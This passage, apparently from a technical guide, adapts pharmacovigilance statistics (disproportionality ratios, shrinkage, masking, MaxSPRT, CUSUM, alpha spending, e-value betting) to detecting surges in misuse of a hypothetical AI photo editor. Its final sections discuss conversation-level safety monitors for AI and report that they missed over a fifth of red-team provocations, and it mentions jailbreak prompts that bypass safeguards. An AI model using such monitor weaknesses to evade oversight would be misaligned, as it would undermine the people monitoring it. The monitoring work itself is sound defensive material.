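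In *Bayesian data mining in large frequency tables* (1999), the statistician William DuMouchel estimated the amount of shrinkage from the data instead of fixing it in advance, as analysts do with the half-report formula. He worked with FDA reports on 1,398 drugs and 952 reactions, which make 1.3 million possible pairs, most with one report or none. His method, empirical Bayes, uses all the pairs to estimate how much the true ratios of observed to expected reports vary, then combines this general pattern with each pair's own count. If ratios above 10 are rare in the whole table, a pair with one report and a ratio of 50 is probably a fluke, and its score ends up near the average. A pair with hundreds of reports keeps almost exactly its own ratio.

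The FDA routinely uses a version of DuMouchel's method, and its published plots show how much the method can shrink raw ratios. A pair with one report and a raw ratio of 10,000 gets a score close to 1. To score above 5, a pair with two reports needed a raw ratio of about 10,000, a pair with ten reports needed about 100, and a pair with twenty needed about 10. The figures would probably differ for a company with a few dozen features, because the shrinkage would depend on the company's own table. With so few pairs, the company could estimate only roughly how much true ratios vary.

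Shrinkage delays the detection of real problems as well as false ones. That delay is acceptable for most harms, but a company should have someone review the first report of a sexual image of a child without waiting for more.

Borrowing evidence from similar harms can recover some of the lost time. A reporting form might offer "nudity", "harassment" and "impersonation" as separate categories, and victims of the same kind of doctored picture might choose any of them. The 30 reports could then be split into three groups of 10, each less likely to stand out. Drug safety has the same problem because its lists of medical terms are long. *Semantic Similarity-Informed Bayesian Borrowing for Quantitative Signal Detection of Adverse Events* (Haguinet, Painter and colleagues, 2025) tested a method in which reports of one reaction raise the score of closely related reactions to the same drug. For 69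 drugs, the method caught 57% of the reactions in a reference set based on changes to official labels, compared with 50% for the ordinary information component, and raised alerts five months sooner on average. It also produced more false alerts, so its overall accuracy was slightly lower.

### Thresholds for a signal

Evans and colleagues proposed three minimum criteria for a signal, which analysts still use: at least 3 cases, a PRR of at least 2, and a chi-squared statistic of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the four cells are from what they would be if feature and harm were unrelated:

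χ² = N(ad − bc)² / [(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

Chance alone produces a chi-squared above 4 just under 5% of the time. The photo editor has 30 cases, a ratio of 4.5 and a chi-squared of 57, so it easily meets all three criteria.

Most signals concern problems that are already known. Evans and colleagues tried their criteria on the 15 newly marketed drugs with the most reports in Britain and found 481 signals between 1996 and 1998. Of these, 70% were known side effects and 13% probably came from the disease being treated. The remaining 17%, about 80 signals, needed further evaluation. In one quarterly update, Bate and colleagues' method picked out 1,004 pairs of drug and reaction, of which 307 were potentially serious. Only 53 of those involved new drugs, and 12 were missing from the standard reference works. A developer can likewise expect most signals for a photo editor to concern abuses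 that its testers predicted, so the method mainly helps staff decide what to read first.

Disproportionality analysis also misses some real problems. In the Dutch database, Scholl and colleagues found that the odds ratio detected 60% to 87% of known reactions, depending on how many reports they required and how long the reactions took to appear. At least 93% of its signals were known reactions. These results probably overstate how well the method works, because the researchers treated the official product information as correct, and earlier signals from the same kind of analysis may have led to some reactions being listed there.

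The choice among the three measures seems to matter less than the threshold the company sets. Haguinet and colleagues cite a comparison across several databases in which the threshold often affected performance more than the algorithm did. They add that more complex methods haven't consistently outperformed simple ones based on two-by-two tables.

### Which features to compare

The choice of comparison group can change the result substantially. *Metformin-associated diarrhea in FAERS* (Chen and Xu, 2026) studied a diabetes drug long known to cause diarrhea. Metformin's odds ratio for diarrhea was 2.72 when compared with all other reports in the FDA's database, but 1.95 when compared only with other diabetes drugs. People with diabetes have more digestive trouble than most, and several other diabetes drugs also upset the stomach.

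The photo editor's ratio is sensitive in the same way. Most of the assistant's other features can't make pictures, so, as expected, sexual images make up a larger share of the editor's reports. Suppose the company also has an older image generator, which makes pictures from written descriptions, and that 20 of its 220 reports concern sexual images of real people. Compared with the image generator alone, the editor has a PRR of 1.65 and a chi-squared of 3.5, both below the threshold.

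Both comparisons are legitimate. The first suggests that the editor has brought more of a particular harm than the company's typical feature. The second suggests that the editor may not be much worse than a tool the company already sells, but that tool may also be a problem. Comparison with a close substitute is most useful when it reveals a difference. For example, FDA scientists compared two drugs that doctors had used interchangeably to treat children with an overactive thyroid, and found strong signals of severe liver injury for propylthiouracil but not for methimazole.

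### Masking

Suppose that, in the same month, people discover how to make the older image generator undress celebrities, and 540 more reports arrive about it. In the table, c rises from 60 to 600 and the other cells stay the same. Sexual images now make up 26% of the reports on other features, compared with 15% for the photo editor. The PRR falls from 4.5 to about 0.6 and the odds ratio from 5.1 to about 0.5. The expected count rises from 9 to about 50, so the information component becomes negative. The editor now seems safer than average, even though it still has the same 30 complaints.

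This effect is called masking. It is easy to undo here because staff can see which feature is responsible. If they remove the image generator's reports from the table, 40 of the remaining 1,580 reports on other features concern sexual images, and the editor's PRR is 5.9.

Drug regulators faced masking on a large scale during the pandemic. By October 2021, after nine months of COVID-19 vaccine reports, those vaccines appeared in 778,681 of the 1.6 million reports collected since 1990 in VAERS, the American database of suspected vaccine reactions. In *Signaling COVID-19 Vaccine Adverse Events*, Harpaz, DuMouchel and colleagues (2022) examined seven conditions with strong masking, including inflammation of the heart muscle, and found that the standard methods could miss signals for these vaccines or detect them late. Detection was also harder because the vaccines appeared in almost half of all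 reports, which capped the observed-to-expected ratio for any reaction to them, as a group, at about two.

Removing the responsible product by hand is impractical with thousands of pairs to check, so Harpaz and colleagues used logistic regression. For each reaction, the method finds the products most strongly associated with it and adjusts the background for every other product to account for them. In the photo-editor example, it would compare the editor with what remains after accounting for the image generator. It can also help when one report names several products. If a victim reports that someone found a picture with the assistant's web search and altered it with the editor, the regression tends to give more weight to whichever feature also appears in other reports of that harm. If the two always appear together, it can't separate them and lowers both scores to reflect the uncertainty.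 The regression only partly solved the masking problem.

Serious masking is uncommon in large drug databases and mainly affects rarely reported reactions, according to *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations*. However, Harpaz and colleagues list small databases without much variety, new products and rare events as conditions that make masking likely, and an AI company with twenty features and one recent launch may meet all three. Reports about the new feature can also mask problems with older ones. If the photo editor attracts hundreds of reports of sexual images, a new problem with the image generator will look ordinary by comparison.

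### What the ratios cannot show

The 30 reports in the table don't show how many pictures people made. There could be 40 victims or 40,000, depending on how many found out and complained. A high ratio also doesn't prove that the editor caused the harm, since some people may be mistaken about which tool made the picture they reported. Someone has to read the reports and, where possible, find the matching requests in the logs.

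The ratios can also miss a launch that increases every kind of misuse. Suppose that every kind of misuse of the editor triples, and reports triple with it. Then a is 90 and b is 510, but the harm's share of the editor's reports is still 15%, the PRR is still 4.5, and the odds ratio is still 5.1. The information component falls from 1.7 to 1.3 because the editor now accounts for a larger part of all reports, which raises the expected count.

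The PRR can also change while the amount of harm stays the same. If the company fixes a billing scam that had produced 100 of the editor's 170 other reports, sexual images become 30 of 100 reports and the PRR doubles to 9. If instead a new scam adds 800 reports, the PRR falls to 0.9. Awadallah, Irfan and colleagues (2026) considered this possibility in *Infectious Complications and Toxicities of the Teclistamab Plus Daratumumab Combination*. People reported some well-known side effects of the two cancer drugs less often with the combination than the figures for each drug would suggest. The researchers warned that this didn't mean a lower risk, and repeated the analysis without the infection reports in case these had reduced the other side effects' share of the total.

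A low ratio is therefore poor evidence of safety, and even a combination of methods can leave a question open. When European regulators investigated whether AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine caused the rejection of corneal transplants, they found no disproportion in the reports and no more rejections than they would expect by chance among vaccinated people. Yet the assessors judged that 3 of the 18 cases had a probable link to the vaccine and the other 15 a possible one. The regulators concluded that the evidence as a whole did not support a causal link, and took no action. Bizimungu and colleagues, who worked on the assessment, write that assessors sometimes have to admit that nobody knows the answer yet.

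Many published analyses are less careful. The number of papers using disproportionality analysis rose from 40 in 2017 to 180 in 2021, and almost three quarters of such papers distort their findings in some way, for example by implying that a drug causes a reaction. Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues (2024) give these figures in *The REporting of A Disproportionality Analysis for DrUg Safety Signal Detection*, which explains READUS-PV, a checklist with 14 items for the main text of a paper. Researchers following the checklist should name the comparison group and the thresholds, publish the four cells of the table and the expected count, and state that the analysis alone can't prove causation or measure incidence.

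If an AI company published only a ratio of 0.6 for its photo editor, the figure would be accurate but misleading. Publishing the four cell counts as well would at least let outsiders see that 600 reports about other features were lowering the ratio. However, the checklist doesn't tell researchers how to do the analysis, as *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* points out. Its value in reducing false positives is also still speculative, according to *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*.

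### Why not use rates?

AI developers may not need disproportionality analysis. Regulators compare shares of reports because they don't know how many people use a drug. A developer knows how many requests each feature receives, so it could calculate reports per request and avoid most of the problems above. This may be why no AI developer appears to have published a disproportionality analysis of its misuse reports.

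The objection is right for the developer's own logs. In the earlier example, the photo editor had 15 misuses per 10,000 requests and everything else had about 0.5, so comparing shares would add little. If all kinds of misuse tripled together, the rate would triple too, and misuse of another feature could not mask the increase. A company that judges a random sample of requests every day should start with these rates.

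Reports from users and victims are harder, even when the company knows its exposure. Suppose the editor received 3 million requests during the month and the other features received 87 million. The 30 reports of sexual images then amount to 10 per million requests, compared with 0.7 per million for the other features. The ratio of these rates is 14.5, more than three times the PRR. The gap arises because the editor attracts more complaints of every kind, about 67 per million requests against 21 elsewhere, which is 3.2 times as many. The figures fit together exactly, apart from rounding:

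Rate ratio = PRR × ratio of overall reporting rates = 4.5 × 3.2 = 14.5

The choice between the rate ratio and the PRR depends on what causes the 3.2. If the editor really causes about three times as much harm of every kind per request, the rate ratio is correct and the PRR leaves out a large part of the problem. But if the company gave the editor a prominent "report this image" button while users of other features have to search for a form, the 3.2 reflects how easy it is to complain. The PRR removes that effect, provided the button increases all kinds of complaint by the same factor. Publicity about one kind of harm would still distort the PRR.

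The company can compare the two explanations using its random sample, which doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to complain. If overall rates of misuse in the sample are similar in the editor and elsewhere, the button is the more likely explanation.

### Where exposure is unknown

A charity that runs a hotline for victims of image abuse has no access to any company's request counts. Like a drug regulator, it can instead compare products by the share of their complaints that concern a given harm. Knowing the request counts would not fully solve its problem. Regulators who estimate how many people received a vaccine can calculate how many cases of an illness to expect, but they have to compare that number with reported cases. Bizimungu and colleagues note that the extent of underreporting is unknown and may depend on how aware and motivated people are.

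Apps built on a developer's model are an intermediate case. The developer can usually count the requests from each app, but it may not know which of the app's functions they came from or how many people sent them. Complaints go first to the company that runs the app. If several of these companies pass on complaints with a description of the harm, the developer can compare the share of each app's complaints that involve sexual images, for example, and investigate an app where that share is unusually high. An app will look worse than it is if its company passes on only the worst complaints, and it will be missing from the comparison if the company passes on none.

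Use of open-weight models may go unrecorded, so reports may be the only basis for comparison. But every report in the table has to name a product, and someone who finds a doctored picture of herself often can't tell which model made it. If investigators use only the cases where they can identify the model, they will overrepresent products that leave a visible mark on their pictures.

Even inside one company, requests aren't always a fair unit of comparison. One request to the photo editor produces one picture, whereas an agent that browses the web may send hundreds of requests to book a single trip. The agent would have a very low rate of misuse per request because it makes so many. The company could count tasks or users instead, but each unit might rank the features differently, as happened with the opioid painkillers. Comparing shares of reports avoids having to choose a unit.

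### Screening hundreds of pairs

A company with 40 features and 25 categories of harm has 1,000 feature-harm pairs to watch. Many will have only a handful of cases in a month, and some will stand out by chance. Awadallah and colleagues compared 79 kinds of side effect at the conventional 5% level and warned that about four would look unusual by chance alone. At the same level, the company should expect about 50 of its 1,000 pairs to look unusual by chance, roughly half of them unusually high.

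Rates need shrinkage as much as shares do, even when the exposure is known. But the company can use its request counts to calculate the expected number of reports. Across the whole assistant, people reported sexual images once per million requests, so the expected number for the photo editor, with 3 million requests, was 3. It had 30, which gives a shrunken information component of log₂(30.5 / 3.5), or 3.1. For complaints from outside the company, which have no usable denominator, the company can still calculate the expected number from the two-by-two table.

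Either way, people have to check the results. In 2021 the European Medicines Agency processed about 1.7 million reports on COVID-19 vaccines and identified more than 900 potential signals. Its safety committee validated 21 of them for further investigation.

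## Testing for a surge as data arrive

Staff who screen many pairs of features and harms at once will get some false alarms by chance. Testing for a single harm every day creates a similar problem, because each test could produce another false alarm.

### Why daily checks inflate false alarms

Suppose the photo editor's company tests every morning whether misuse has risen, using all the data since launch, and raises an alarm the first time the result is significant at the 5% level. If misuse hasn't changed, the first check has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The overall chance grows to 14% after 5 checks, 19% after 10, 25% after 20 and 37% after 100, according to *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, which studied the same practice in medical research. The chance continues to rise towards 100% as long as the checks continue.

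Those figures apply to tests on cumulative data, where each day's test reuses the data from earlier days. If each test used only the latest day's data, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 days would be 64% (1 − 0.95^20).

A sequential test lets the company check repeatedly for a surge while keeping the overall chance of a false alarm below a set limit. Each check requires stronger evidence than a single test would. Testing only once, a month after the launch, would also limit false alarms, but a real surge would then harm people for weeks before anyone noticed.

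### Wald's test and its weakness

*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) set out the first method for testing any kind of data as they arrive, the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT). It compares how well two hypotheses predict everything observed so far.

Suppose the company watches for sexual images of real people, and its reviewers confirmed an average of 2 cases a day across the assistant before the photo editor launched. They count each account once, since a user who makes ten pictures in an evening would otherwise look like ten independent cases. After the launch they confirm 3 cases on the first day, 5 on the second and 6 on the third. The cumulative count, O, is 3, 8 and then 14, while the expected cumulative count, E, is 2, 4 and then 6.

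One hypothesis is that the launch changed nothing. The other is that it multiplied misuse by some number r. If cases arrive independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the ratio of the two probabilities is:

LR = r^O × e^(−(r − 1)E)

For a doubling (r = 2), the ratio is 1.1 after the first day, 4.7 after the second and 41 after the third, meaning that the three days of data are 41 times as probable if misuse has doubled as if nothing has changed. Under Wald's rule, the company raises the alarm if the ratio reaches an upper limit and concludes that there is no surge if it falls to a lower limit. If the company accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing a real doubling, the limits are about 18 and 0.1, so it raises the alarm on day three. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

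But the company has to choose r beforehand. If it had chosen r = 10, to detect a tenfold surge, the ratio would have fallen to 0.00002 on the first evening, and staff would have concluded that there was no surge. On average, the ratio rises only if misuse has grown by a factor of more than (r − 1) / ln r. For r = 10 that is 3.9, so even a tripling would count as evidence against a surge. A very small r delays the alarm. With r = 1.2, and cases continuing at the same pace, it would not come until day seven.

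The lower limit can also end the monitoring too early. With r = 2, four ordinary days of 2 cases each would end it, even though somebody might post a new way around the safeguards on day five. A company can instead drop the lower limit and sound the alarm at 20 (1 divided by 0.05). The chance of a false alarm is then at most 5%, no matter how long the monitoring lasts.

### MaxSPRT

Researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tried Wald's test on vaccine data in 2002 and 2003. The difficulty of choosing r led the Vaccine Safety Datalink team to develop a version without that choice, the maximized sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT, as Lieu, Kulldorff and colleagues (2007), in *Real-Time Vaccine Safety Surveillance for the Early Detection of Adverse Events*, explain. At every check it uses whichever r fits the data best, which is simply O/E. Substituting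 that into Wald's ratio and taking the logarithm gives:

LLR = O ln(O/E) − (O − E)

The statistic is zero whenever O is no larger than E, because only an increase matters. For the photo editor, with an alarm limit of 3.63, the first three days look like this:

| Day | Observed so far (O) | Expected so far (E) | LLR | Cases needed for an alarm | Cases needed in a single ordinary test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
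| 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.2 | 7 | 6 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 1.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 3 | 14 | 6 | 3.9 | 14 | 11 |

The statistic crosses the limit on day three. The last two columns show that repeated checks raise the number of cases needed. On that day, MaxSPRT requires 14 cases, while a company that had planned to test only once would need 11.

The limit is higher than in Wald's test, where the logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, because picking the best-fitting r after seeing the data always favors the surge hypothesis. The limit also depends on how long the company plans to monitor, because without an end date the statistic would eventually cross any fixed limit by chance. *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (Kulldorff and Silva, 2015) gives exact limits for a 5% risk of a false alarm: 3.63 if monitoring ends after 20 expected cases, 3.86 after 60 and 3.95 after 100.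 At 2 expected cases a day, monitoring would last 10, 30 and 50 days. The photo editor's statistic on day three, 3.862, is above the 30-day limit by less than 0.01 and below the 50-day limit. The company must therefore fix the end date before it sees the data, because otherwise it could pick a date that gives the result it wants.

The published limits come from exact calculations, but Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, describe a simulation that is easier to follow:

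1. List the planned checks and the number of new cases expected before each one, for example 2 a day for ten days.
2. Draw a random number of cases for each check from a Poisson distribution with that average, as if there were no surge.
3. Calculate the statistic at every check from the cumulative totals, and keep the largest value.
4. Repeat this a million times, and take as the limit the lowest value that no more than 5% of those largest values exceed.

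The published limit of 3.63 allows for a check after every case, so the simulated limit for ten daily checks would be somewhat lower. A company that uses the published limit is slightly too cautious about declaring a surge.

### How quickly it detects a surge

Kulldorff and Silva's tables also show how long an alarm takes. With the ten-day plan and 2 expected cases a day, MaxSPRT would almost always detect a tripling, after 1.3 days on average. It would detect a doubling 92% of the time, after about three and a half days, but a 50% rise only 45% of the time. The 50-day plan raises the chance of detecting a 50% rise to 98%, but the alarm takes about 15 days on average.

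Longer plans are attractive because a surveillance system that is already running can continue for a few more months at little cost, whereas every extra patient in a clinical trial costs money. For that reason, Kulldorff and Silva rank the length of surveillance as least important, after the chance of detecting a problem and the time needed to detect it.

They also suggest ignoring alarms based on one or two cases. With continuous monitoring and the ten-day plan, a single case in the first seven minutes after the launch would otherwise cross the limit. If the company requires at least three cases, the limit falls from 3.63 to 3.29. The chance of detecting a doubling then rises slightly, to 94%, and the average delay shrinks by a few hours. Kulldorff and Silva recommend a minimum of three to six cases.

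All these figures assume that the background rate is known exactly. Silva and Kulldorff (2026) write in *Package ‘Sequential’*, the manual for the standard software, that this assumption is safe if the historical data contain at least five times as many cases as the planned limit on expected cases. For the ten-day plan, the company would need 100 earlier cases, or 50 days of records from before the launch. With fewer cases, it should use a conditional version of the test, which allows for uncertainty in both the old and new rates.

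MaxSPRT is still the usual choice for vaccines. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, a review of the field, found that 61% of 18 studies used some form of it and 56% checked their data weekly.

### Expected cases must follow exposure

So far the example has assumed steady use. Suppose instead that the background rate is 2 cases per million requests, and that requests double daily after the launch, from 1 million on the first day to 2 million and then 4 million. The company should expect 2, 4 and 8 cases, or 14 in total by day three. Reviewers have confirmed 14. The statistic goes from 0.2 to 0.3 to 0, and there is no alarm. If the company had kept E at 2 cases a day, it would have wrongly announced that its safeguards were failing, when cases had risen only because use of the editor had grown.

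Vaccine researchers update E in the same way. In their study of a new meningitis vaccine, Lieu and colleagues multiplied the historical rate of each illness by the number of doses actually given. One case of low blood platelets in week 12 raised the statistic to 1.6, which then fell as more people received the vaccine without falling ill. After 106 weeks there were 2 cases against 0.73 expected, and the statistic was 0.7, well below the limit of 2.86.

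Updating E tests only for a rise in the rate. To detect a rise in volume, the company can run a second test in which E comes from a traffic forecast made before the launch, and split the 5% risk equally between the two tests. The plan also ends sooner when use grows quickly. At steady use, 20 expected cases take ten days to accumulate, but if use doubles daily, the total passes 20 on day four.

A staged launch can remove the need for a background rate. Software companies often run canary tests, in which they give a new release to randomly chosen users first and compare them with everyone else. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) develops sequential tests for this purpose that let engineers stop a bad release early, even when the overall frequency of events changes over time. If a random half of users receive the photo editor and it causes no extra misuse, each new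 case is equally likely to come from either half, however much traffic changes.

Lieu and colleagues used a similar comparison, with matched rather than randomly chosen patients. The first three cases of facial paralysis were all in the vaccinated group, which gave a statistic of 2.08. The fourth was in the comparison group, which lowered the statistic to 0.52. If the first five cases had all been in the vaccinated group, the statistic would have crossed the limit of 2.89. The comparison group soon had more cases than the vaccinated group.

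### Alpha spending

The simulation recipe is hard to use in practice because nobody knows on launch day how many cases to expect by Thursday. Alpha spending avoids this problem. The company divides its accepted 5% risk of a false alarm, usually written as alpha (α), among the checks. It calculates the threshold for each check only when it knows how much people have used the feature.

Suppose the company plans to use 0.5 percentage points of its allowed false-alarm probability each day for ten days. On day one, with 2 cases expected, the threshold is 7, because chance alone would produce 7 or more cases 0.45% of the time. On day two, the cumulative threshold is 11 if use has stayed the same and 14 if it has doubled. On day three, with steady use, it is 13, so the original 14 cases would set off the alarm.

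Any part of the false-alarm budget that the company doesn't use at one check is available at the next. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* (Silva and Maro, 2026) gives an example in which investigators split a 5% budget evenly between two checks. At the first check they have 4 cases, each with a one-in-three chance of falling in the weeks just after vaccination if the vaccine is harmless. They can raise an alarm only if all 4 fall in those weeks, which uses 1.2 of the 2.5 percentage points allotted to that check. With 3 more cases at the second check, the remaining budget allows an alarm if at least 5 of the 7 cases fall in those weeks.

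The schedule is a matter of judgment. Using most of the budget in the first days makes sense if the company expects people to attack the editor as soon as it appears, but it leaves less for detecting a jailbreak that someone finds in the third week.

### CUSUM charts

Any test that adds up all the data since launch is slow to detect a late surge. Suppose the photo editor has exactly 2 cases a day for the first month. Then a forum user posts a prompt that gets past its safeguards, and cases jump to 6 a day. With the 50-day plan, MaxSPRT takes seven days to raise the alarm because the 60 ordinary cases dilute the new ones.

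A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart avoids this by discarding evidence of quiet periods. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for industrial inspection. Each day the company updates a score from that day's cases, x, and the number it expected that day, m:

new score = max(0, old score + x ln r − (r − 1)m)

The added term is the logarithm of Wald's ratio for a single day. With r = 2, an ordinary day with 2 cases would lower the score by 0.6, but the score can't fall below zero, so it is still at zero when the surge begins. Each day with 6 cases then adds about 2.2, and the score reaches 2.2, 4.3 and 6.5 over the first three days.

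A CUSUM chart will eventually produce a false alarm if it runs long enough, so the company can't keep the total risk of one below 5% and instead sets the average time between false alarms. With an alarm threshold of h, the average wait for a false alarm is at least e^h checks. For daily checks, a threshold of 5.9 means a false alarm no more than about once a year on average. The late surge would cross this threshold on the third day. In the original example, where misuse rises right after the launch, the score is 3.7 on day three, and the alarm would come on day five if cases continued at 6 a day.

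### E-values as bets

A newer family of tests treats monitoring as gambling. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which an imaginary bettor starts with 1 unit of money and bets repeatedly against the hypothesis under test. Every bet must be fair, meaning that the bettor can't expect to gain if the hypothesis is true. The bettor's wealth is called an e-value. If the hypothesis is true, the chance that the e-value ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, so raising an alarm at 20 keeps the total risk of a false alarm at or below 5%, however long monitoring continues.

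For the photo editor, the hypothesis is that there is no surge. A bet on doubling multiplies the wealth each day by 2^x × e^(−m), where x is the number of cases that day and m is the number expected. With 2 cases expected, a day with none leaves 14% of the wealth, a day with 3 increases it by 8%, and a day with 6 multiplies it by almost 9. Starting from 1, the wealth is 1.1 after the first day, 4.7 after the second and 41 after the third. These are the same numbers as in Wald's test, because his ratio is a fair bet.

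Treating the test as a series of bets makes other valid strategies easier to see. The company can divide the initial money equally among bets on increases of 1.5, 2 and 3 times, which brings its wealth on day three to 28, still enough for an alarm. It can change the bets every morning using earlier data, as long as it fixes them before the day's count arrives. It can also keep some money for bets that start later, which would help with late surges, because a single bet on doubling loses almost everything in a quiet month and then needs ten days of 6 cases to recover.

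The methods compare as follows, assuming steady use and 6 cases a day once a surge is under way:

| Method | False alarms | Alarm when the surge starts at launch | Alarm when it starts after 30 quiet days | Fixed end date? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 5% test every day | About 19% after 10 checks, and rising | Day 3 | 4th day of surge | No |
| SPRT for a doubling, upper limit only | 5% in total | Day 3 | 10th day | No |
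| MaxSPRT | 5% in total | Day 3 with a 10-day plan, day 4 with 50 days | 7th day with a 50-day plan | Yes |
| Alpha spending, 0.5% a day | 5% in total | Day 3 | Plan has ended | Usually |
| CUSUM for a doubling | At most about one a year on average | Day 5 | 3rd day | No |
| Bets split among three sizes | 5% in total | Day 3 | 7th day | No |

The choice among the methods that limit total risk hardly matters in the first days after a launch, but it matters more later. A company could reasonably use MaxSPRT or alpha spending for the launch period and run a CUSUM chart indefinitely. None of the limits in the table holds if the expected count is biased, which negative controls can reveal, or if staff later revise the cases they have counted.

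### Which groups stand out among reports

All of these tests need an expected count, which is difficult to estimate for complaints from users and victims. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai and colleagues avoid estimating one by testing which groups are over-represented among the reports. They need to know only each group's share of the product's users.

Suppose a group makes up 10% of users, and the administrator wants an alarm if the group sends more than twice that share of reports. The hypothesis to bet against is that the group sends at most 20% of reports. Each new report multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ(x − 0.2), where x is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is the size of the bet. With λ at 0.5, a report from the group multiplies the wealth by 1.4 and any other report multiplies it by 0.9. If exactly 20% of reports come from the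 group, the average multiplier is 1, so the bet is fair. An algorithm adjusts λ after each report, based on the reports so far.

The administrator runs a separate bet for every group. To keep the risk of any false alarm at α, the wealth must reach the number of groups divided by α. With 29 groups and a 10% risk, that is 290 instead of 10. Because wealth grows exponentially, the higher threshold delays detection by much less than a factor of 29. If the group really sent 40% of reports and λ stayed at 0.5, the wealth would typically pass 10 after about 32 reports and 290 after about 79.

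Some groups report harm more readily than others, so a group can be over-represented among reports without being at greater risk. Dai and colleagues therefore require an assumption about reporting. Suppose a group files at most b times as many reports per actual harm as the population does on average. If the group is over-represented by a factor of at least β, its risk of harm is at least β/b times the average. For example, with β at 1.75 and b at 1.25, its risk is at least 40% above average. If b could be as large as β, the alarm doesn't show that the group's risk is above average.

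They tried the method on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They analyzed the reports in the order VAERS received them and divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. They took each group's share of vaccinations from government figures, but had to estimate the shares for combinations of age and sex by multiplying the separate figures. When set to detect twofold over-representation, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on March 23, 2021, after 61 reports. When set to detect threefold over-representation, it flagged them on April 5, after 80 reports. The twofold test flagged boys aged 12 to 17 on May 8, when most of them were not yet eligible for a vaccine.

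A simpler test based on averages was faster, flagging the young men on February 22 after 34 reports, but its guarantee against false alarms holds only approximately. The researchers had to block it from raising an alarm during the first 25 reports. A stricter version took 69 reports. The researchers also shuffled the reports into 100 random orders. Within the first 100 reports, the approximate test found a group in all of the orders, the betting test in about 80, and the strict test in about 20.

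The replay makes detection look easier than it would have been, because the researchers knew to look at myocarditis. They suggest that case studies in early 2021 could have prompted a real administrator to do the same. If the administrator had instead watched 1,000 different reactions in each of the 29 groups, the wealth would have had to reach 290,000 rather than 290. The logarithm of 290,000 is 2.2 times that of 290, so the alarm might have taken roughly 135 reports and come between April 20 and May 8, which would still have been useful.

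The conclusion is also weaker than it sounds. To justify the twofold threshold, Dai and colleagues assumed that people without myocarditis in any group would report it at no more than twice the population's average reporting rate. Under that assumption, the alarm shows that some of the young men's cases were real, but not how common real cases were. Even without a vaccine, young men are more prone to myocarditis than most people, but the test compares their reports with their share of vaccinations, not with their usual share of the disease.

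In a second experiment, they simulated complaints from people refused mortgages by three large American lenders. Among applicants with low debt relative to their income, they looked for unusually high refusal rates in 115 groups defined by age, sex and race. With a threshold of 1.2, the betting test needed 403 to 638 reports on average to flag a group, depending on who was most likely to complain, and the groups it flagged first had 1.65 to 1.70 times the average risk of refusal. With a threshold of 1.8, it needed 4,629 to 16,425 reports. The approximate test was again much faster, but in one setup the groups it flagged had on average only 1.05 times the usual risk. Dai and colleagues recommend starting with a low threshold and raising it as reports accumulate.

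For misuse, the "group" could be a feature. In the earlier example, the photo editor received 3.3% of requests and 10% of reports, so it is over-represented threefold among reports. But if its report button accounts for all of the excess, β/b is 1.

Testing by region would work in a similar way, and might reveal a technique spreading in one language before it shows in the worldwide total. Testing by account type needs more care. Suppose accounts less than a week old make up 10% of users but produced 25% of misuse reports before the launch. A test against their share of users would probably flag them with or without a launch. To find a surge, the company should compare their current share of reports with the earlier 25%.

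A patient's age and sex determine the group for a vaccine report, but staff have to trace a doctored picture to a request in the logs before they can assign the report to a region or account type. Reports they can't trace drop out of the test.

### Monitors that follow one conversation

Some recent work on AI monitoring uses the same mathematics for a different purpose. Kurečka and colleagues monitor a single AI agent and raise an alarm when its surroundings stop matching the predictions of a model of those surroundings. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that follows one answer or conversation as it unfolds. A separate program scores its safety at each step, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score falls below a threshold. The researchers use labeled examples to choose a threshold at which at most a set share of safe conversations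 cause alarms.

On mathematics problems, two monitors based on e-values caught more wrong answers than this simple rule, but the simple rule raised its alarms earlier, about halfway through the solution. On conversations in which testers tried to provoke harmful answers, every monitor missed more than a fifth of the failures because the safety scores themselves weren't good enough.

"False alarm" means something different for a conversation monitor than for a surge test. A surge test with a 5% limit would raise a false alarm after about 1 in 20 harmless launches. A conversation monitor with the same limit could stop 5% of all safe conversations, or 50,000 a day if the assistant had a million. Detection delay is also measured in steps within a conversation instead of days. The monitor can prevent a particular picture from being made, which a surge test can't do, but it can't show that the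 number of people attempting the same thing rose from 2 a day last month to 6 today.

The company can combine the monitor with a surge test by counting the conversations the monitor stops and running the test on the total. The result may be misleading on launch day, however, because Schirmer and colleagues guarantee their false-alarm rate only if the labeled examples resemble the conversations being monitored, and examples from before the launch contain no requests to edit a photo. If the monitor wrongly flags beach pictures as abuse, the surge test will detect a rise in false alarms rather than in abuse.

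## Why alarms are false and surges are missed

A sequential test limits only the false alarms caused by chance. If the expected number of cases is too low, more data will only make a false alarm look more convincing. If it is too high, the test can miss a real surge. Vaccine researchers have run into several causes of such errors, and a company could run into most of them in the first week after a launch.

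### Early users differ from later ones

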